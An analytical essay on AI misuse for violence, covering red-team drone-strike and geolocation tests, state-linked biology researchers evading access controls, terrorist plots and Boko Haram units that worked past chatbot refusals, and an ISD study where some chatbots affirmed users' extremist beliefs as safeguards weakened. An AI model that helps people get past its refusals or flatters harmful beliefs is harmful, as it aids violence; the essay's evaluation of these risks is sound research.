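Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published with the case studies, describes what models can do on such tasks when they work alone. The company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave each model a written brief and a simulated drone. The model wrote flight software, launched the drone and used the results to revise its code before the next launch. In the strike test, each model had five trials at each level of difficulty, with twelve launches per trial.

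The table shows what share of flights succeeded. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the other models are versions of Claude.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine strike settings combined | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
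| Drop loads within 5 m of a target moving at running pace | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under 50% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. When satellite navigation dropped out, Opus 5 still got about a third of its flights to within five metres of their destination, but every model failed at the hardest setting, which fed the drone false positions. Opus 5 beat both Mythos models in the strike tests. Anthropic keeps the Mythos models from the general public because of their capabilities, and these results suggest that restricting the most capable general model won't necessarily restrict the best one for a particular weapons task.

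The strike rates include the early launches, when the model was still finding its mistakes, so a model whose software did not work until the tenth launch would score badly. A real weapons developer would also have the internet, human colleagues and real test flights, which is another reason Anthropic regards the results as a floor. But the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made part of the job easier. Software that worked in this simulation would probably need much more testing before it worked on a battlefield. The Frontier Red Team did not measure uplift, and it expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

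The team also tested how well models can locate people, which has long required trained intelligence analysts. Mythos Preview guessed where 6,000 outdoor and other social media photographs without location data were taken, with a median error of 37 km. Top players of an online geography game have a median error of 151 km, although they see different pictures and can look around the scene. From a week of someone's posts, the best model located the person's home with a median error of about 20 km, and weaker models were not far behind at 26 to 31 km.

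Speed may matter more than accuracy here. In a test that used invented social media accounts, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess 37,000 words, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic points out that the cost of such labour has protected many people whose details are already online. However, the tests mostly resemble searching for someone in a large city rather than pinpointing a target on a battlefield.

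Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a related experiment in which models had to use a real drone to find and follow a person in an office. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, followed the person more closely than a reference program that people had written with AI help. But it could not get from room to room, because it had built a poor map and flew the drone at a wall it mistook for a doorway. One weak step was enough to make the whole task fail, as may have happened with the Yemeni rocket.

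### Five cases of biological research

The scientists in the biological cases also had training and institutional support. Anthropic does not name the institutions or countries. The table describes only the type of help and what the company could infer about progress.

| User, as Anthropic assesses them | Help from Claude | How far the work had got |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on an unauthorised platform, with work planned at a military institute | Blocked from helping with a grant application; later edited research documents | Apparently past the proposal stage |
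| A researcher in a region where Claude is not offered | Planned studies, analysed data and edited text over several weeks | Early, but probably with access to virus samples |
| A customer of an unauthorised reseller, applying for a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | A funding proposal |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a database of toxins and design software | Computer-based design |
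| A researcher in a national programme | Helped with computer-based design of toxins and with progress reports | Computer-based design |

The first two projects involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties and can make a virus more dangerous. In the third, the grant application's stated aim was to weaken a virus. The researcher in the fourth was looking for painkillers and other medicines, and the work in the fifth was also presented largely as medical.

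How much Claude contributed seems to have depended on the model. The researcher in the second case could get help only from older, weaker models, and Anthropic judges that the uplift was mainly clerical. In the third case, by contrast, Opus 5 supplied the proposal's central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The proposal took an hour, but Anthropic does not report whether it was good or won funding.

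Anthropic also missed activity outside its own services. The platform in the first case sent requests to a competitor's model after Claude refused them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not name that model or disclose whether it answered. The operator also returned to Claude within days of the ban.

Anthropic's five cases involve working scientists, whom the laboratory trials of AI assistance have so far left out. Many specialists expect a different danger. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled groups and states.

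### Can a company judge foreign science?

Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that people connected with hostile states, who routinely get round its access controls, are doing research with possible military uses. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and does not think the cases show that a biological attack aided by Claude is close. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that it doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research at the military institute into a weapon.

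It is hard to tell what such research is for because it is dual-use. Scientists trying to detect a dangerous new form of a virus early may want to know which changes would make it more dangerous, and so would a weapons programme. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

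Anthropic adds that sophisticated users hide their intent, so open malice is often a sign of an amateur. This is plausible, but it means that a scientist wrongly suspected of weapons work can say very little to clear their name, since a careful weapons scientist would also give a harmless explanation.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that studying these pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because all of them already threaten public health in some part of the world. Military institutes, including those in the United States, also study infectious diseases to protect troops. He thinks nobody can determine what relationship the research had to a weapons programme, if any, without seeing the scientists' publications, their funding, their institutions' connections and other evidence that the country has an active programme.

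The users' efforts to conceal themselves are the strongest reason for suspicion, but they also have an innocent explanation. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but it could also mean that scientists in a country where access is blocked wanted the best tools for their careers. A second biosecurity expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases could fit legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. That is harder to explain as a wish for better tools, though it could be ordinary caution about unpublished work.

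Two specialists who read Anthropic's findings before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence for the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's, and the published evidence does not support it.

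Koblentz seems right about what the cases prove, but that does not make the bans wrong, because the users had broken the rules about where Claude is available, whatever their research was for. A mistaken public accusation of weapons work could harm a scientist much more than losing a useful tool through a mistaken ban, so the company has good reason to leave out names. But without names, outsiders cannot check the company's judgement against the evidence Koblentz would want.

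Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which helps put the five cases in proportion, but the company did not publish how many of the 35 worried it. Weber wants to deny these models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because he believes those countries are developing prohibited biological weapons. The search shows that this would shut out many people doing harmless research. The few it is meant to stop cannot be reliably identified.

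Anthropic has a stake in this argument. In its post on drone and targeting tests, it calls for democracies to protect their lead in AI chips, and cases of Chinese and Russian misuse support that position. This is no reason to think the cases are false. No US law required Anthropic to publish them, so we can infer little about what happens on competitors' services from their lack of similar accounts.

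### An alleged toxin plot in India

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two younger men. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that the National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism agency, accused them of planning to poison people in public places with the toxin ricin, under the guidance of Islamic State handlers abroad. The doctor allegedly turned his home into a secret laboratory.

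The evidence that the suspect in the Indian ricin plot used AI is thin. It comes from Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment compiled from news reports. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites this assessment as reporting that he used at least one public AI chatbot and ordinary search engines in his research, and describes the case as an early example of someone seeking knowledge from a chatbot for a toxin plot. Since he also had search engines and a medical education, it's impossible to tell from these accounts whether the chatbot gave him anything he would otherwise have lacked.

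It is also uncertain how far he got. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, written soon after the arrests, reports that the police believed he had begun to make the toxin but were still analysing its purity. According to Alexe, investigators concluded that he had not yet managed to isolate it. Alexe also cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving this toxin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made only crude preparations.

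The NIA took over the investigation in January 2026, according to Gujarat Samachar's *NIA chargesheets three in alleged ISIS-linked bioterror plot*. That article and News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) both report that the agency charged all three men before a special court in Ahmedabad in May. In the latest reported step, the court refused the doctor bail in August. It reasoned that a professional doctor could not be unaware of how serious the toxin was, and that the home laboratory and an illegal pistol made his intentions clear, according to Chavda's *અમદાવાદ* (2026). The allegations against the three men still have to be proved at trial.

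## Attack planning by individuals and armed groups

Public lists of violent plots involving AI are short. The ICCT counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which terrorists or other extremists used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Its October 2026 analysis covers twelve plots, all involving chatbots. The analysis examined whether chatbots help people prepare attacks, so it excluded propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI.

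Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, has a longer list. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports over 30 publicly known cases in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant" for terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. The two lists probably overlap, so their totals should not be added together. They also differ in scope, since the longer one includes mass violence, which need not have a political motive.

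### What "linked to" leaves open

The announcement does not define "linked". The natural reading is that the attackers used AI at some point in their preparations and that more than 70 people died in the attacks. This does not establish that the AI's answers were correct, that the attackers acted on them, or that fewer people would have died without the chatbot.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each attack on the list had a 60% chance of succeeding with AI's help. The list would show 70 deaths whatever the chance of success without AI. If that chance were 50%, AI would account for a sixth of the deaths, or about 12, but if it were 5%, AI would account for about 64.

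The total may also depend on a handful of attacks, so adding or removing a single mass shooting could change it a lot. The average is a little over two deaths per case, and because plots that the police stop in time kill nobody, some of the other attacks must have killed many more.

The number of known cases is growing, and *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a marked rise over that year. Some rise would have occurred even if chatbots were useless to attackers. If the share of people who use chatbots grows from a tenth to a half, the share of attackers with a chat history will grow by roughly the same amount.

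Security agencies rarely release what attackers asked AI or what they did with the answers, according to the German broadcaster DW. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises Broekaert and Webber's finding that people in the 2025 plots used AI to learn, research and plan faster, to visualise scenarios and to get interactive, step-by-step guidance. A search engine can also do much to speed up learning, research and planning, but it is much worse at giving interactive guidance.

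### Four cases involving individuals

In January 2025, a serving US soldier shot himself in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the vehicle exploded. Several bystanders suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

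OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, and information can be public but hard to find. But the soldier had years of special forces experience, so he was better able than most people to manage without a chatbot. He also seems to have been determined to die. Some attack would probably have happened anyway, though perhaps in a different form.

AI probably mattered even less to the violence in Pirkkala, Finland, where a 16-year-old stabbed three pupils at a school in May 2025. All three survived. GNET reports that the attacker used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. Stabbing someone requires no specialist knowledge, so he probably needed nothing from a chatbot that he couldn't have found elsewhere. But a chatbot can help a teenager who writes badly produce a fluent manifesto, which may bring the attack more attention without making it deadlier.

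The man arrested over the home-made bomb on New York's subway tracks had a technically harder task. Instructions for home-made bombs circulated in print and online long before chatbots, so he could probably have found them without AI. His statement that he "used AI" does not show whether he could have followed them without help, because he could have meant anything from a single question to weeks of advice.

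In the Montreal case, police suspect that the teenager was planning a school attack motivated by extremist beliefs. They arrested him before any attack, so even if the allegation is true, it is unknown whether the plan would have worked.

The public evidence does not show that AI was necessary in any of these four cases. In two of them, there are fairly good reasons to think it was not. The other two, the New York and Montreal cases, are unclear, and a full record of the conversations could change the assessment of either.

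### Boko Haram's AI units

Much more detail is available about one armed group, Boko Haram. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published Juelich's study of the movement in July 2026. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and a group known as JAS. Juelich interviewed 27 former members, about twice each. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command. They were well placed to know how the factions used AI, but they may overrate its importance because it was part of their own work.

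Former members of both factions described special AI units that worked behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. The units asked chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Most lower-ranking fighters could not use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions to those above them.

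HSToday notes that this structure makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. It probably also helps the group spot bad advice, because a unit that handles many questions and hears what happened when fighters followed the answers can learn when to trust a chatbot. Someone planning a single attack has little chance to learn this.

Former ISWAP members described repeated in-person training sessions that foreign jihadist operatives gave between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. A former member quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* remembered the trainers using a projector to show leaders how a chatbot worked. The trainers also supplied laptops. JAS members said they had also received training, through different contacts.

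Juelich infers that other branches of the Islamic State have probably had similar training, because the organisation shares technical skills among its branches. This seems plausible, but her interviewees all came from the Nigerian movement, so the study can't confirm it.

The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks. Interviewees described the refusals as manageable, and trained users often got the help they wanted. Some of that help was not obviously harmful, because many questions were about ordinary matters such as vehicles and logistics.

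### How much did the group gain?

Former members repeatedly said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives, coordinate attacks by smaller units, and identify and repair captured weapons. Some said it had improved their armed drones. A few said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties, but its use of AI remained limited to conventional weapons and attacks.

According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that any attack was possible only because of AI. ASIS International quotes a passage from the study that seems to go further, describing several improvements that together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, which no single improvement would have allowed. The two statements are compatible if AI was responsible for only some of the improvements.

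If the group fought better after a visit from the foreign trainers, it would be very hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI, because the trainers brought equipment and experience as well as advice about chatbots. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI spreads along the same routes that have long carried weapons skills and drone expertise.

The interviewees' own explanations don't establish AI's effect either. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said they then learned from AI that a much smaller force was sometimes better. But commanders who have just lost 60 fighters have a strong reason to try something else, with or without a chatbot's advice. Boko Haram was also extremely dangerous before it had AI. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the movement emerged in the early 2000s, most of them before OpenAI released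 ChatGPT in late 2022.

In one of the best-known successes, ISWAP members who had seen long motorcycle jumps in a film used AI to learn how to jump the trenches around military bases. A former member told Juelich that after repeated practice they could do it in an attack. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that 18 fighters died during the training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but in this case fighters died through trial and error even though the group used AI.

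Some evidence supports the general picture, even if the gains are uncertain. Members of two rival factions, with different trainers, gave similar accounts of how their groups organised the work. In the article on MCAC's website, Graig Klein, a researcher at Leiden University, also says the findings are consistent with his own research. Both factions kept paying for subscriptions and staffing these units, which suggests that commanders valued AI, though they could have been wrong about how much it helped.

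### When the interviews took place

Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. MCAC's article dates the last ones to mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. The best authority is Juelich, who wrote in December 2026 that she had conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026.

Small Wars Journal probably confused when the interviews took place with the period they describe. According to eNCA, the study covers the use of AI from 2023 through 2024, and only one former militant could speak about 2025. If so, the evidence about training sessions in 2025 presumably depends on that one person.

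Most of the interviewees were therefore describing events that were at least several months old, and sometimes more than two years old, involving models that are now obsolete. AI companies told the New York Times in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved significantly since then. The study does not assess whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. The models have also become much more capable, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can now expect better help than Boko Haram got in 2024.

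### Lone attackers and organised groups

Different kinds of attackers may want different things from AI, so VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares four categories of violent actor. A simpler division between lone attackers and organisations already explains a good deal of the difference.

Someone planning an attack alone has no instructor or colleagues. In the past, such a person might have sought advice from other extremists, one of whom could have been an informer. Asking a chatbot avoids that risk, but it leaves a record that the company may notice, as OpenAI did months before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

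An armed group needs less basic instruction than a lone attacker because it already has weapons and experienced fighters, but it attacks repeatedly, so small improvements add up. If, for illustration, AI added two percentage points to the chance that an attack succeeds, a lone attacker who tries once would average 0.02 additional successful attacks, while a group that carries out 50 attacks a year would average one additional success every year. A gain too small to notice in a single attack could therefore do considerable harm over a long insurgency.

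Individuals and armed groups also respond differently to obstacles. Steph Guerra of RAND, whom ADF quotes on biological threats, thinks that cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with few resources, whereas a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught. The Boko Haram interviews fit this view. When a chatbot refused to help, members could ask their foreign trainers what to do, an option few teenagers have.

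Public evidence is biased towards lone attackers, because police in Europe and North America search suspects' phones and computers, and some of what they find comes out in court. An insurgent unit's laptops rarely become evidence in a public trial. Before Juelich's study, this bias could have given the impression that AI was mainly a tool for isolated individuals.

### A faster search engine or a new kind of adviser?

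Sceptics argue that chatbots mostly do what search engines already did. People planning attacks have long been able to study targets through online maps and photographs, and AI only makes this quicker. Terrorists also tend to choose cheap, reliable methods that take little research, such as knives and vehicles. And chatbots sometimes invent facts, which is a serious drawback for someone handling explosives. Subrahmanian (2026) takes a moderate version of this position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, arguing that AI will not transform terrorism overnight but will lower the barriers to planning, recruitment and propaganda.

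Juelich told AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, that jihadists have long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders. She considers it new that chatbots give step-by-step instructions and let people ask specific questions.

Chatbots have the greatest advantage over manuals when something goes wrong. A manual explains how equipment is supposed to work, but a person whose equipment has failed needs to know why, and may not know which words to search for. A chatbot can ask what happened, suggest an explanation and revise it after the next attempt. It can also answer spoken questions, as one former Boko Haram member said, which presumably helps people who don't read well. In its own tests, Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of chatbots' responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

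The sceptics' account fits the Las Vegas and Pirkkala attacks fairly well, but it fits Boko Haram less well. Former members described using chatbots to ask about unfamiliar captured weapons and to review failed attacks, and general web pages answer such questions poorly. But Boko Haram also had human experts to consult, so a fair test of uplift would compare the chatbots with those experts as well as with a search engine, and nobody has been able to make that comparison.

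AI could have serious effects even if it only works as a faster search engine. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mainly use AI for "operational assistance", such as surveillance and choosing targets. These tasks are not technologically sophisticated, but difficulties with them have traditionally complicated attacks. If AI removes enough small difficulties, some people who would have given up may carry on. Researchers would need to study abandoned plans as well as completed attacks to detect this.

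Complete conversation logs would settle part of the disagreement. Isolated factual questions would suggest that the user had treated the chatbot as a search engine. If the user repeatedly reported failures and then did better, that would be good evidence that interactive advice had helped. At present, AI companies have the logs, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interview material. Hersman has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine this information while protecting classified and commercial secrets.

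## Incitement: AI propaganda and conversations that encourage violence

In everyday language, incitement means encouraging other people to commit violence or another crime. It comes before someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack, because by then they have usually decided on violence. AI could contribute to incitement in two ways: extremists can use it to make propaganda, or a chatbot's replies can reinforce a user's grievance in a private conversation.

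### What the law counts as incitement

The US Constitution protects most speech that advocates violence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. It can therefore punish a speaker who urges an angry crowd to burn down the building in front of it, but generally not someone who writes online that such buildings deserve to burn.

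European laws cover more speech. EU countries must criminalise publicly advocating terrorism, including by glorifying attacks, if this creates a danger that someone will commit one. Britain bans publishing statements that encourage the public to commit terrorism, even if no attack is imminent. A separate British law against stirring up racial hatred doesn't require any call for violence. But *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), an official review of British terrorism law, explains that making people sympathise with terrorists' aims is not enough to count as encouraging terrorism. The terrorism offences often don't cover pictures of atrocities either, whether or not AI made them.

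These laws were written for human speakers. Someone who publishes a leaflet written by AI has seen the text and is responsible for it like any other publisher. The laws are harder to apply to a conversation with a chatbot. Hall points out that a chatbot can't commit a crime, that urging a chatbot to support terrorism is not a terrorism offence, and that its replies to a single user reach nobody else. A private conversation therefore falls outside British terrorism law, however inflammatory it is, unless the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one. If the chatbot posts in public, prosecutors would usually have to prove that the person who prompted it could predict what it would write.

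Hall also considers whether the developer could be liable. He thinks that the maker of a general-purpose model is too remote from any eventual violence to be liable as a terrorist. He suggests a new offence, similar to the one British law already has for hacking tools, of making or supplying a program such as a chatbot that is specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality. He prefers this to an offence defined by terrorism, because it would be very hard to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce the narrow range of statements that terrorism law forbids.

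Hall seems to have come to see new laws as less urgent. In January 2024, after a chatbot he was testing glorified Islamic State, he wrote that new terrorism laws were necessary, according to TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*. Eighteen months later, he knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise terrorists and saw little evidence of an existing problem requiring new laws, though he thought acting early might have some benefit. His term ended in November 2026, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website, so any further recommendations will come from his successor, Rupert Jones.

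### Propaganda for an audience

In October 2024, *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) divided research on the subject into predictions of what terrorists might do with AI and controlled tests of what the tools could produce. Researchers have since documented a good deal of actual use. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that in June 2025, Islamic State's Khorasan branch presented AI to its supporters as a morally neutral tool and advised them on which products to use. Jihadists have also set up Telegram channels to teach one another about AI.

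Neves found similar activity among "sovereign citizens", who deny that the government has authority over them. They share the cost of chatbot subscriptions and promote a chatbot that gives their movement legal advice. People who follow bad legal advice may end up in conflict with the courts, which can deepen the grievance that drew them to the movement. But Neves thinks extremists of all kinds still use AI much less skilfully than cybercriminals do.

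Most known uses of AI in propaganda are translation, mass production and restyling. An expert group convened by GIFCT (2025), a forum that works with technology companies to keep terrorists off their services, concluded that AI lowers the skill needed for these tasks and helps altered material get past automatic filters. The group rated AI-assisted recruitment as a less prevalent threat than AI's use in radicalisation or attack planning. These ratings are expert judgements informed by known cases, and the group did not measure how many people the propaganda persuaded.

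More propaganda does not necessarily bring more recruits, because an audience has limited time. If sympathisers each watch ten of a group's videos a month, and AI lets the group make 100 videos instead of ten, they may still watch only ten each. They might find the new videos more persuasive, but Hall points out that extremely persuasive terrorist propaganda already exists without AI. Translation is a more plausible way to gain recruits, because it can reach people who could not understand the material before.

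### Synthetic images during riots

In July 2024, an attacker stabbed three girls to death in the English town of Southport, and riots spread across the country. Lopes Buarque (2026), who analysed posts from two accounts on X, argues that false AI-generated images helped start the violence. Although posts can show which images circulated and how widely, they can't show why people joined a riot. A powerful rumour that could spread without images was also circulating.

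After the stabbing, false claims spread quickly that gave a made-up name for the attacker and described the attacker as a Muslim migrant, according to ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024). The first riot broke out the following evening. Full Fact's *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* reports that one post by an actor turned activist, which repeated the story and called for action against Muslims, had over 850,000 views within 48 hours of the attack. AI images may have added to the anger, but the riots could probably have started without them.

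Images could matter more for sustaining hostility afterwards. Analysts cited by The Independent think the networks behind the Southport rumours have since relied heavily on AI images to turn people against Muslims and migrants. Tell MAMA's *How AI generated images fuel anti Muslim anti migrant sentiment online* describes a London School of Economics study of 622 posts from prominent far-right sources, in which images of racist conspiracy theories got about 30% more amplification than other content. The study measured attention, and people who share an image may already agree with it. It also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the subject.

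Indonesia had a similar case in August 2025. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* reports that a video that appeared to show the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden spread about two weeks before mass protests peaked. Looters ransacked her home during the protests, but the timing alone does not show that the deepfake caused the attack.

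However, it isn't clear that anyone used AI. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that the minister called the video a deepfake but also explained that someone had spliced together clips of a real speech. Ordinary editing software can do that. People also had other reasons to be angry with her and with the government. Asia News Network's *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials’ homes as unrest escalates* reports that she really had questioned whether the state budget alone should pay teachers, and that looters allegedly broke into another official's house at around the same time. The protests had grown after a police vehicle killed a motorcycle taxi driver at a rally against lawmakers' perks, according to ARY News' *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025). The video may have helped looters choose her house,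 but the unrest had much larger causes.

### Private conversations

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had formed a relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika and came to believe that she was a sentient angel guiding his destiny. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) describe the chatbot as affirming his fantasies without explicitly advocating terrorism. They call such a conversation a closed loop because nobody else is there to disagree.

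Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, tested how ten chatbots respond to users with extremist views. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work. Two analysts played the user, and each held separate conversations with every chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, they played someone curious about extremist ideas, then someone who already believed them, then someone thinking of acting on them. That made 180 conversations of ten exchanges each, or 1,800 replies.

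Both analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A reply scored 4 if it clearly reinforced harmful beliefs, and 5 if it endorsed or helped with harm.

| Chatbot | Type | Average score | Replies scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
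| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, the chatbot of a social network popular with the far right, produced three-quarters of the high-risk replies. It often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. Yet no chatbot suggested violence, and even Arya argued strongly against it and recommended legal political action. Its replies would therefore be very unlikely to meet the American test for incitement, and in a private conversation they would not break British terrorism law. Hall's proposed offence comes closest to covering such a system, but prosecutors would have to prove that its makers had designed it to stir up hatred.

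Among the nine mainstream chatbots, one reply in 30 was high-risk. More than half of their replies challenged the user or set boundaries. Some misunderstood the user. Replika, for example, answered a hostile remark about Jews by thanking the user for a pair of jeans. The mainstream chatbots did not become more careful as users came closer to acting. They gave 23 high-risk replies to curious users, 12 to committed believers and 19 to users who were thinking of acting. Nine replies in that last group were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome.

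Dukić and colleagues conclude that companions are riskier than general-purpose chatbots, with average scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The difference makes sense, since users are unlikely to want a companion that constantly contradicts them. But the study included only three companions, and they differed a lot. Nomi gave two-thirds of the companions' high-risk replies, while Character.ai had a lower average score than Gemini. The results are better evidence about particular products than about companions in general, and companies have since replaced some of the tested models.

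The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations the chatbot adopted views it had rejected at the start. Dukić and colleagues suspect that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Part of the rise may come from the test itself, because the analysts improvised their later messages and pressed harder when a chatbot yielded. A lonely teenager might change the subject instead of pressing harder as a committed extremist might.

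### Does any of this cause violence?

The ISD study measured what chatbots wrote to analysts posing as users, not whether the conversations changed anyone's beliefs. ISD acknowledges that there is limited data connecting such conversations to real-world action. In an article written after the 2025 Pirkkala school stabbing, GNET described Chail as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise himself towards political violence. There are far more known cases of people using AI to plan attacks. This may be partly because investigators can easily recognise a question about explosives, while months of sympathetic conversation are harder to interpret.

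Even Chail's case doesn't settle whether chatbots lead people to violence. Someone who already wants to kill the Queen may confide in a chatbot because it won't object, in which case the plan led to the conversation. A full transcript would help if it showed that the violent idea first appeared in the chatbot's replies, or that the user was wavering until the chatbot approved, but it still could not show what the user would have done without the app.

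Hindsight after an attack also makes almost any material seem dangerous. Hall gives the example of Darren Osborne, who had been obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs before he murdered a Muslim worshipper in London in 2017. Other viewers watched it without attacking anyone. Hall observes that people generate a lot of harmful content online but little terrorism results, so much of the worst AI-made material may have no bad effect.

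Comparing similar groups of people would provide stronger evidence, but violence is so rare that even a large effect could go unnoticed. If one person in a million commits an attack each year and a companion app doubles that risk, the expected number of attacks among a million users would rise from one a year to two, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Researchers could more realistically measure changes in hostility or support for violence, for instance before and after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable. Such changes would matter, though most people who support violence never commit any.

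One good reason to take private conversations more seriously than mass propaganda is that earlier ISD research, cited by Dukić and colleagues, found one-to-one interactions more relevant to radicalisation than broad exposure to extremist content. That research concerned conversations between people, so it is uncertain how far it applies to chatbots.

### Chatbots that argue back

If conversations with a chatbot can strengthen extremist beliefs, they might also weaken them. The best-known evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then had a short conversation with a version of GPT-4 instructed to rebut their evidence for it, while others discussed an unrelated topic with it. The rebuttals reduced belief in the theory by about 20%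 on average, and the effect persisted two months later.

This is encouraging, because conspiracy theories were also the most common problem in the high-risk replies ISD recorded. But believing in a conspiracy theory is very different from planning violence, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A committed extremist can close the chat or switch to a chatbot like Arya. The experiment also shows that a few minutes of conversation can change a firmly held belief, which is a reason to worry about chatbots that reinforce such beliefs.

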